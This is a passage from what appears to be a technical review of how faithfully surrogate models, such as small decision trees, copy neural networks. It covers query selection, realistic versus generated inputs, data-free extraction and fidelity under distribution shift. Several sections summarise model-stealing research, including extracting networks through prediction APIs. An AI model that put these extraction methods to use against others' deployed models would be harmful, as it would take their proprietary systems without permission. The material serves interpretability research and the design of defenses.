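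For decision trees, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the importance-weighted method of Beygelzimer and colleagues, which needs only labels. They compared it with a method that also needs the server to accept incomplete inputs and reveal which leaf each one reaches. On two of the four data sets, the label-only method took 13 times as many queries (244,188 against 18,323 on the census data), and on a third it took about 1.5 times as many, though they call the efficiency comparable. It needed fewer only on a survey about steak, where the copy was 73.1% accurate and the original 52.1%. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 21% of the test records, so that copy was not faithful to the original.

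Comparisons like these vary several things at once, so the review *SoK* (2026) does not rank copying methods across papers. It recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, gives such figures for one logistic regression copied by another on census records with 68 features. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

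| Queries | Disagreement, random queries | Disagreement, uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| 50 | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% |

Uncertainty sampling was slightly worse than random sampling at first, but by 1,000 queries it had almost reached the fidelity that random sampling needed 5,000 queries to reach. Theory predicts this pattern for halfspaces when the copy can match the original exactly. Most of the saving in queries appears only once disagreement has fallen to 0.6%, and a depth-3 tree imitating a network would stop improving long before then.

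Choosing queries near a boundary also depends on the oracle giving stable answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a server that drew a slightly different linear model for every query. The active methods failed because their queries lay so close to the boundary that the answers were nearly random. Random queries still located the boundary, though it took many more of them. An analyst could have the same problem with a language model whose decisions on borderline applications vary from one run to the next.

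### Selection rules compared on fidelity

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, measured fidelity directly for four image-classification networks. The copies were networks of the same design, and the candidates were 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with no particular connection to the four tasks. Each rule picked between 10,000 and 30,000 of them:

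- Uncertainty sampling took the images with the highest entropy under the current copy.
- The coverage rule took images whose predicted probabilities were farthest from those of the images already labelled.
- The boundary rule took images that the smallest change would push across the copy's own boundary.
- A combined rule made a shortlist with the boundary rule and then applied the coverage rule to it.

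The next table shows each rule's fidelity minus that of random selection, in percentage points, averaged over the five query budgets that Pal and colleagues tried.

| Network's task | Uncertainty | Coverage | Boundary | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Clothing | 7.7 | 9.9 | 7.4 | 12.0 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
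| Traffic signs | −0.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The choice of selection rule made a large difference only for the clothing network. Uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection in six of the 20 comparisons, and the coverage rule did worse in one, which fits the earlier results from chemistry. Advantages of about one point could be noise. For example, on the clothing data, the combined rule's fidelity fell by 2.4 points when its budget rose from 20,000 to 25,000 queries.

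The source of the candidate queries mattered far more. When Pal and colleagues queried the networks with 100,000 images of random noise, fidelity was between about 11% and 46%. With 10,000 photographs picked at random, it was between 62% and 92%. The networks gave most of the noise images the same few labels, so the copies were trained on almost no examples of the other classes.

With 10,000 queries, receiving the network's class probabilities instead of its top label also raised fidelity by 3 to 14 points. An analyst who runs the network in-house can usually get the probabilities with no extra effort, and on these tasks they would generally improve fidelity more than a better selection rule would.

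The choice among active rules can matter more in other experiments. *Marich* (2023) reports that copies trained with its own rule agreed with the original anywhere from about as often as copies trained with rival active rules to roughly 30% more often.

### Realistic inputs against clever selection

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tested how much of a copy's success comes from having realistic inputs. They gave the copier a random share of the training images of a CIFAR-10 network with 95.54% accuracy, had that network label them with probabilities, and fitted a new network to those labels. A tenth of the images gave a copy with 79.21% accuracy, and half gave 92.09%. On a language task, where the original network scored 83.64%, the corresponding figures were 77.85% and 81.94%.

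A copier with half the images makes five times as many queries as one with a tenth, so these figures alone don't separate the effect of realistic queries from the effect of more queries. Shafran and colleagues also let the copier fill the rest of a fixed budget, equal to the size of the original training set, with random noise, photographs of house numbers, or photographs of other kinds of object. A copier with 1% of the training images gained up to 50% from the extra queries, while one with half of them gained at most 1.4%.

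In their tests with noise, accuracy was 79.21% with a tenth of the training images. Adding nine times that number of noise images raised it to 82.56%, while adding only four times that number of real images raised it to 92.09%.

Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to realistic inputs matters more than the policy for selecting queries, though their evidence on policy is weaker than that on inputs. They cite active-learning studies on CIFAR-10 in which careful selection improved results by up to 5% when a tenth of the data was labelled. That gain is useful, but it is less than half of the 13 points gained by going from a tenth of the images to half. They also tried an adaptive selection policy on three other image collections and again found that extra queries helped less as the copier's share of real training images grew.

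Oliynyk and colleagues add a comparison of fidelity at equal query budgets, the measurement that matters most to someone interpreting a network. They copied three CIFAR-10 networks using randomly selected images from three sources. The ranges cover results for the three networks, and they measured fidelity on the same 10,000 ordinary test images throughout.

| Queries | Original training images | Similar images (CINIC-10) | Images from a generator |
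|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.3–82.7% | 68.8–73.4% | 65.9–67.1% |
| 10,000 | 90.0–92.3% | 83.2–86.4% | 70.6–73.4% |
| 45,000 | 91.7–95.4% | 87.8–91.8% | 74.0–78.8% |

For every network, 1,000 original images produced a more faithful copy than 45,000 generated ones. The generator was a modern image model prompted for images of the right classes, so its output looked far more realistic than noise. PRELIM's comparison of generators found a similar pattern for small trees, so this pattern is less likely to be limited to flexible copies.

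### Searching for disagreement without data

A copier with no realistic inputs can try to construct useful ones. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, train a second network, the generator, to turn random noise $z$ into images on which the copy and the original disagree. The copy $g$ learns to match the original $f$ on those images, the generator $h$ looks for new disagreements, and the two take turns:

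$$\min_g\,\max_h\ \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(h(z)),\,g(h(z))\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are.

Unlike a committee, this search can find errors that every surrogate would share, but each comparison requires a query. In the standard setting, about 71% of the queries went to training the copy, and the rest went to estimating how to improve the generator.

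For CIFAR-10, the search used 20 million queries in total, about 400 times the number of training images, and produced a copy with 88.1% accuracy, against the original's 95.5%. Querying with photographs from a closely related collection had given 93.5%, with house numbers 66.6%, and with handwritten digits 37.2%. The search therefore makes up for much of the lack of realistic inputs, but it needs a very large number of queries. At the cost given earlier for a language model's short verdicts on loan applications, 20 million queries would come to about $84,000. Copying a network that reads house numbers, an easier task, took two million queries. The copy was 95.2% accurate, against the original's 96.2%, and plain noise had already given 84%.

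Later methods try to use fewer queries. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes work that changes the generator's goal so that it no longer has to estimate how the original responds to small changes in its input. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes a method, DisGUIDE, that looks for disagreement between copies instead. Like other committee methods, it can score inputs without querying the original, but it misses errors that the copies share.

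None of this is likely to transfer easily to the loan tree. Once a flexible copy learns to match the network in one region, the generator has to find disagreement elsewhere. A depth-3 tree can't remove most of its disagreements with the network, so the generator could keep returning to the same few regions. The queries would then be of little use for measuring the tree's fidelity on ordinary applicants.

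### Accuracy, mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

Most of these experiments score a copy by how often it is right on familiar inputs. An interpreter could object that this is the wrong measure, because they want to know what the network does, including when it is wrong and when its inputs are unusual.

The objection is justified for accuracy. Shafran and colleagues found that copies were about equally accurate whether they learned from the network's probabilities, its top labels or the true labels. A model trained without the network's output would therefore have scored about as well as a copy, so accuracy can't measure fidelity. One of Oliynyk and colleagues' copies was more accurate than its original, at 96.67% against 93.61%, but agreed with it on only 93.50% of test images.

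The copies' disagreements with the original networks are concentrated on the networks' mistakes, which an interpreter would most want a copy to reproduce. With 45,000 of the original training images, copies of the same design as their originals matched 95% to 98% of the networks' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes. A likely reason is that a network labels its own training images almost perfectly, so a copy fitted to those labels has very few mistakes to learn from. The training-set baseline has the same weakness, because if the bank's network has memorized its archive, relabelling the archive mostly returns the true outcomes.

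Fresh inputs may help a copy reproduce a network's mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues' figures imply that, for the least accurate of the three networks, a copy fitted to the network's own training images reproduced about 23% of its mistakes. A copy of the same design fitted to 45,000 similar images from CINIC-10 reproduced about 43%, even though its overall fidelity was lower. This evidence is only suggestive, because CINIC-10 incorporates CIFAR-10 and the queries may have included some test images.

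The finding about realistic inputs holds for fidelity as well as accuracy, since both Pal and colleagues and Oliynyk and colleagues measured fidelity. But they measured it on ordinary test images, and the best source of queries could change with the evaluation distribution. One copy that Oliynyk and colleagues trained on generated images had 97.5% fidelity on similar images, compared with 74.0% on real photographs.

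In another experiment, Shafran and colleagues altered the network to give consistent but made-up answers to inputs on which it had low confidence. Queries from other distributions then helped much less, and sometimes left the copy less accurate than if it had used real images alone. Part of the drop came from the alteration itself, which at one strict setting also affected 40% of ordinary images. But the copy had also learned some of the made-up answers, matching them more often than chance. Shafran and colleagues count this as wasted capacity. However, an analyst who wants to know how the network treats strange inputs needs to explain those answers, and realistic queries alone would have revealed very little about them.

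*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) avoids the conflict by reporting fidelity on both uniformly random inputs and test data. Its method copies random forests exactly, so both figures are 100%. A depth-3 tree has only seven tests to divide between ordinary and unusual applicants, so the analyst must decide which group it should describe before choosing where to query.

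## Fidelity on inputs unlike those used for fitting

A decision tree that matches the network on this year's loan applicants may match it less often on next year's. The size of the drop depends on which applicants the tree and the network give different outputs for, and on how much more common those applicants become.

### How far fidelity can fall

Suppose the tree disagrees with the network on 20% of freelancers and on no salaried applicants. If freelancers make up 10% of applicants, overall disagreement is 2%. If the bank then advertises to freelancers and they become half of all applicants, overall disagreement rises to 10%. Had the original 2% come entirely from salaried applicants, the same shift in applicants would have lowered overall disagreement to about 1.1%.

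To generalise this, write $\mu$ for the original distribution and $\nu$ for the new one, and suppose that no input is more than $B$ times as common under $\nu$ as under $\mu$. Then

$$\Pr_{X\sim\nu}[g(X)\neq f(X)]=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\nu(X)}{\mu(X)}\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X)\neq f(X)\}\right]\le B\,\Pr_{X\sim\mu}[g(X)\neq f(X)].$$

With $B=5$, a disagreement of 2% can grow to at most 10%. The freelancer example reaches this limit because every disagreement lies in the group that grew fivefold. The 2% must be measured on fresh inputs drawn from $\mu$, since disagreement on the queries used for fitting is usually an underestimate.

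The bound is much weaker for a tree that fits less well. If the loan tree has a fidelity of 0.91, a fivefold increase allows disagreement of up to 45%, and a twelvefold increase allows up to 100%. The bound also does not cover inputs that never occur under $\mu$. If 30% of new applicants are of a kind the bank has never seen, the tree could disagree with the network on all of them, and the limit rises from 10% to 40%.

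A surrogate can lose fidelity when inputs combine familiar feature values in new ways. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with two features that are always equal in the data used for fitting. The network's output depends only on whether the second feature is positive, and the surrogate's only on whether the first is. The surrogate matches the network perfectly until the features become independent. If each is then positive half the time, the two models disagree on half of all inputs. Every value of each feature has occurred before, so checking each feature's range separately would not reveal the problem.

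For numerical outputs, smoothness can supply a bound where the density ratio can't. *MISLEADER* (2025), a paper on preventing model copying, assumes that both models are $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that their outputs change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. The gap $|f-g|$ can then change by at most $2L$ per unit, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu|f-g|\le \mathbb{E}_\mu|f-g|+2L\,W_1(\mu,\nu),$$

where the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. If neither model's default probability changes by more than 0.01 per 1,000 of income, raising everyone's income by 3,000 adds at most 0.06 to the average disagreement. This works for a linear surrogate, but a tree's output jumps at every threshold, so no finite $L$ exists for the loan tree.

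### Measured shifts

Eshbaugh measured how a shift in the inputs affects the fidelity of a linear surrogate to a network that predicts California house prices. He trained both models on homes in the middle 80% of the income range and scored fidelity with the $R^2$ defined earlier.

| Test homes | Fidelity score | Network's error on true prices | Surrogate's error on true prices |
|---|---|---|---|
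| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity fell sharply on low-income homes but stayed about the same on high-income homes, even though the network predicted prices there poorly and less accurately than the surrogate did. An analyst therefore can't infer a loss of fidelity from a loss in the network's accuracy.

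Eshbaugh attributes the low score to the network's high nonlinearity for low-income homes. Another possibility is that the network's predictions vary less for those homes. A score of 0.65 means the squared disagreement is 35% of the variance of the network's predictions. If that variance halved and the disagreement stayed the same, the share would be 70% and the score 0.30, almost exactly what he found. He doesn't report the variances, so the fall in the score may overstate how much worse the surrogate became.

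In the experiment described earlier, Burger tested the same local surrogates over the whole neighbourhood of the input being explained and on only the 4.3% of test inputs that lay close to it. Compared with always predicting the network's average output, the surrogates reduced squared disagreement by 74% over the whole neighbourhood but by only 26% near the centre. His figures also show how loose the density-ratio bound can be. Testing only on the central inputs makes them about 23 times as common in the test distribution, so the bound allows a squared disagreement above 1, the maximum possible for probabilities, whereas the actual figure was 0.109.

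Lakkaraju and colleagues tested larger, natural shifts. They fitted explanations of a five-layer network to defendants in one US state, students in one school district and patients in one county, then applied them to people from another state, district or county. The table gives fidelity on the fitting data, then on the new population.

| Explanation | Bail | School | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
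| LIME, several local models | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.57 | 0.81, 0.69 |
| SHAP, several local models | 0.76, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.59 | 0.83, 0.68 |
| MUSE, two-level rules | 0.75, 0.59 | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64, 0.61 | 0.65, 0.63 | 0.73, 0.69 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.84, 0.78 |

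ROPE is the method the paper proposes. Its rule-based version also checks slightly altered copies of each fitting input, and it counts the input as a match only if the rules agree with the network on all of them. LIME, SHAP and MUSE lost between 12% and 23% of their fidelity on the new populations, while the versions of ROPE lost at most about 7%.

A small loss doesn't always mean high fidelity. On the school data, ROPE's single logistic regression lost nothing, but its fidelity was 0.57, the same as LIME's after a 16% loss. The starting fidelities are also too high because they were measured on the data used for fitting. Some of each loss may therefore be ordinary overfitting, which a test on new people from the original population would have revealed.

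### Simplified versions of the network itself

Some related research simplifies a network's internal calculations instead of fitting a separate model to its outputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to close nested brackets. They then simplified the attention step, in which the network looks back for the matching bracket, by keeping only the directions in which its internal vectors varied most.

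With only four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, it often gave different answers, while the original remained almost perfect. Another simplification, which forced the network to look back at exactly one position, stayed faithful on unfamiliar patterns but was slightly more accurate than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. A simplified model can therefore understate or overstate how well the original network generalises.

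Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in networks trained to continue Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. In the worst case, where they simplified a single attention component and looked only at predictions of words that had already appeared, agreement with the original network was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap, so the kind of shift matters.

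They suggest that fitting the simplification to unfamiliar data might narrow the gap, but that it could still lose important features that account for little of the variation. A follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), demonstrates this in a small network. When the researchers kept two main directions, the network recognised an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a harder one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. A small tree could have a similar weakness, because it uses its few tests for distinctions that matter for many of the fitting inputs.

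Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, turn this problem into a bound. A dictionary-based explainer describes a network's internal activity as a combination of a few learned directions. Lim and colleagues compare the $r$ main directions of the dictionary with the $r$ directions in which the network is most active on new inputs. If $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ are the projections onto these two sets of directions, the faithfulness gap is $\Delta=\lVert\Pi_{\text{new}}-\Pi_{\text{dec}}\rVert_F$, and

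$$\frac{\lambda_r-\lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2\ \le\ \text{excess loss}\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2.$$

Here $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$ measure the activity along each main direction on the new inputs. The excess loss is how much more activity the dictionary's directions miss than the best possible $r$ directions would.

Suppose activity has two dimensions, with strengths 4 and 1, and the explainer keeps one direction. The best direction misses 1 unit. A dictionary direction 30 degrees away has $\Delta^2=0.5$ and misses 1.75 units, so the excess is 0.75, which equals both the lower and upper limits of the bound. Unlike the density-ratio bound, this one has a lower limit, so a misaligned explainer always misses more than the best one if $\lambda_r$ exceeds $\lambda_{r+1}$.

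The bound covers internal activity, not whether a tree's outputs match the network's, and even for these explainers it captures only part of faithfulness. In one test on GPT-2, an early language model, Lim and colleagues rotated the dictionary to close the gap completely. They then deleted the features that the explainer ranked highest and measured how much the network's output changed. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.44, so the explainer had become worse at identifying what mattered. Refitting the dictionary after the rotation raised the score to 0.96. The adaptation needed only about 2,000 unlabelled activations, but they had to come from the new kind of text.

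### Reaching the new region

Active sampling has the same requirement, because a selection rule can make a rare group more common among the queries but can't select applicants that the candidate source never produces.

In the example with two features, one tree might test the first feature and another the second. A single query on which the features differ shows which one the network uses. The value of choosing queries depends on how often the candidate source produces such inputs:

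| Candidates on which the features differ | Random queries needed, on average | Queries needed by a committee containing both trees |
|---|---|---|
| None | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |

Widening the source from the first row to the last solves nearly the whole problem without any selection rule. Choosing queries saves the most queries in the middle row, where the source can produce inputs in the new region but rarely does. The committee still has to evaluate about 100 candidates there, but this doesn't require querying the network.

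The best way to widen the source is to add unlabelled inputs from the new population. If the bank has 1,000 applications from freelancers, the network can label them immediately, and the analyst can fit the surrogate to some and measure fidelity on the rest. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) gives some evidence that a close match matters. Its experiments used queries from three collections of molecules to copy a network that classifies molecules, and the copies were less faithful when the collection was less like the network's own training data.

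Without examples from the new population, the analyst has to guess what its inputs look like. Uniformly random inputs cover every combination of feature values but, as PRELIM found, they can harm small trees on realistic data. Even a moderately wider spread of inputs can reduce fidelity on realistic data. Burger compared LIME's usual perturbations with resampled real records near each of 250 people in a census data set. On other real records nearby, the surrogates' squared disagreement with a random forest was 0.0172 with LIME's perturbations and 0.0064 with the resampled records. LIME's perturbations differed in several ways. Their wider spread is a more likely cause of the gap than the broken correlations between features, which were probably not the main cause because shuffling the features of the real records barely changed the result.

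When the surrogate's decisions affect which inputs come next, running it can reveal where the analyst should widen the candidate source. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, which fits a decision tree to a network that controls something, such as a cart balancing a pole. A small mistake by the tree can tip the pole to an angle that would never occur under the network's control. As *MAVIPER* (2022) explains, VIPER therefore runs the current tree, records the situations that arise and the action the network would take in each, and adds these to the training data. It samples more heavily from situations where the worst action would have serious consequences, fits a new tree and repeats. The candidate source therefore shifts to include the situations that the tree's decisions lead to. This doesn't help with the loan tree, since its outputs don't determine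 who applies next.

### Disagreement as a warning

A committee can also be useful after fitting. If its members agree on the original applicants but often disagree on new ones, the original data weren't enough to determine how the network treats the new applicants. In the two-feature example, the trees would disagree on half the new inputs, and the analyst would see this without querying the network.

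*Predictive Scale-Bridging Simulations through Active Learning* (2022) uses a similar check for surrogates of slow physics simulations. Each time the program uses the surrogate, it computes an uncertainty measure and runs the full simulation if the measure is too high. The bank's analyst could likewise show the network's own decision whenever the trees disagree about an application, and use those applications as the next queries.

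Disagreement within the committee is a much stronger sign of low fidelity than agreement is of high fidelity, because all the trees can make the same mistake, as in the earlier example of very high incomes. The committee also needs trees that rely on different features. If the fitting program always breaks ties in favor of one feature, every tree may test that feature, and the disagreement that would signal a problem never appears. A distance check, which flags applicants unlike any in the fitting data, can catch some of the cases the committee misses because its trees agree. Even with both checks, a few random queries from the new population are still needed to measure fidelity directly.

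### What a small surrogate gives up

Queries that reach the new region may still not produce a tree that is faithful everywhere. Suppose the network approves salaried applicants earning over 30,000 and freelancers earning over 60,000, and incomes in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 100,000. The surrogate has only one income threshold.

| Surrogate's threshold | Fidelity for salaried applicants | Fidelity for freelancers | Fidelity when 10% are freelancers |
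|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 100% | 70% | 97% |
| 45,000 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 60,000 | 70% | 100% | 73% |

With queries drawn from the original applicants, the best income threshold is 30,000. If a selection rule draws most queries from freelancers and the fit doesn't use importance weights, the best threshold becomes 60,000. The surrogate then matches the network perfectly on freelancers, but its fidelity on the original applicants falls by 30 points. Under an objective that protects the worse-off group, the best threshold is 45,000. More queries can't remove this conflict, but a tree with four leaves can, because it can test employment type first and then use a different income threshold for each group.

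Importance weights can't remove the conflict either. Weighting the data to match the original applicants restores the threshold of 30,000 and largely undoes the effort to cover freelancers.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' results suggest that the same conflict occurs in practice. On the bail data, the fidelity of ROPE's single rule set was 11 points lower than MUSE's on the original population and 2 points higher on the new one. It was 6 points lower and 8 higher on the diabetes data, and 1 point lower and 12 higher on the school data. Using several rule sets, one for each cluster of people, improved fidelity on both populations in all three cases. The comparison with MUSE doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, since the methods' rules differ in form and size, and ROPE also uses the network's outputs on altered inputs while MUSE relies on the original data.

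### Active against random queries under shift

None of this shows whether actively chosen queries beat random ones after a shift. The main experiments with readable surrogates can't show it either, because Arzamasov and colleagues (PRELIM), Lu and Ester (Active Decision Set Induction), and Bastani and colleagues (trees) all scored their surrogates on held-out data from the original source. No published experiment appears to have fitted small trees or rule sets to a neural network with equal numbers of actively chosen and random queries, then compared their fidelity on a naturally shifted population.

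Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, come closest. Their surrogate is a finite automaton, a diagram in which each character of a word moves the reader from one state to another and the final state determines whether to accept the word. A learning program proposes an automaton and then needs a counterexample, meaning a word on which the automaton and the network disagree. Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples in two ways:

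- The active search built a second automaton from the network's internal states, looked for words on which the two automata disagreed, and queried the network on those words.
- The random search queried up to 1,000 random words of each length.

The networks recognised words with balanced parentheses among other letters. Both searches started with the same two example words and had 400 seconds.

| Network | Fidelity, active search | Fidelity, random search | Deepest nesting handled, active | Deepest nesting handled, random |
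|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

Weiss and colleagues measured fidelity on the networks' training words, which had up to 11 levels of nesting and looked nothing like random words. Only about two in a million random words of 28 characters are balanced and nested at least four deep. The random search was therefore fitting to a different distribution from the one used in the test.

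That makes the random search a weak baseline. Random draws from a source of properly nested words might have found the same counterexamples, so the result shows the combined effect of a better source and better selection. The searches also had the same amount of time rather than the same number of queries, and the active search had access to the network's internals. An automaton can also add states as needed, whereas a depth-3 tree allows only a few tests.

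Another of their experiments shows that when a network is too complicated for a compact surrogate, queries can reveal how it treats unfamiliar inputs without producing a surrogate that is faithful even on familiar ones. An LSTM trained to recognise email addresses made no mistakes on its training or test words. The active search soon found that it wrongly accepted "25.net", while the random search found nothing new in 400 seconds. But the automaton had grown to 134 states by then, and its accuracy on the training words was close to random.

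Tramèr and colleagues, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), compared active and random queries at equal budgets. They copied several kinds of model using only class labels, then measured how often the copies agreed with the originals on ordinary test records and on uniformly random inputs. The baseline used only uniformly random queries, while the active version started with such queries and added inputs for which the current copy's predictions were uncertain.

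For linear models, the active version was clearly better than the baseline on both distributions, and about 830 queries gave more than 99% agreement. For neural networks, it had little advantage at the budgets tested. With an average of 108,200 queries, the copies agreed with the originals on 99.16% of test records and 98.24% of uniform inputs, so fidelity can be higher on inputs unlike those used for fitting. Agreement was also higher on test records for multiclass logistic regression, probably because those records tended to lie far from the decision boundaries.

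These copies were the same type of model as the originals, so they avoided the conflict that arises with a small tree. Uniform queries also covered the whole input range, so both test sets lay within the range queried. Tramèr and colleagues didn't try the method on decision trees and expected it to work badly on them because tree-fitting programs are greedy.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports a more recent comparison on a related problem. Its surrogates predict how well a robot will perform under different task conditions, not what it will do. On three tasks, active testing typically reached random testing's lowest error with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. Here too, both methods could choose from the full range of conditions.

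### A fair test

A fair test would vary the candidate source and the selection rule separately, extending the earlier proposal for comparing committees with random sampling. The experimenter could use data with a natural divide, such as two states or two hospitals, train one network on the first population and keep it fixed. Candidates would come from the first population alone, the first population plus generated inputs, or a mixture that includes unlabelled records from the second population. For each source, the experimenter would compare random queries with uncertainty sampling, a committee and a coverage rule.

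If random queries from the widened source do as well as chosen ones, the gain came from widening the source. If chosen queries do better only when the source includes the second population, the selection rule depends on examples from that population. The person designing the widened source shouldn't see the second population, because they could tune the generator to it.

All versions should get the same query budget, counted as before. Besides a plot of fidelity against queries, *SoK* recommends reporting the number of queries needed to reach a fixed fidelity. It also recommends stating whether the count is of requests or network evaluations, because some explanation methods evaluate the network many times per request.

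The experimenter should score every surrogate on fresh records from both populations. Uniformly random inputs would make a useful third test, because *SoK* warns that ordinary test data can miss whole branches of a tree. The experimenter should also report the fidelity of a single-leaf tree on each population, because otherwise a change in the mix of approvals could look like a change in surrogate quality.

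Fitting another tree of the same size to a large labelled sample from the second population would show roughly how faithful such a tree can be there, and so how much fidelity could still improve with better queries. Repeating the test at depths 3, 6 and 10 would show whether the trade-off between fidelity on familiar and unfamiliar inputs weakens in deeper trees.

Before scoring, the experimenter should also record how often the committee disagrees on inputs from each population. Comparing those rates with the loss of fidelity would test whether disagreement predicts it.

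The number of shifts tested matters more than the number of test records. Several thousand records are enough to estimate the difference between two trees precisely, but they all come from a single shift, from one hospital to another. A claim about shifts in general would need perhaps 20 pairs of populations, with results reported separately for each pair.
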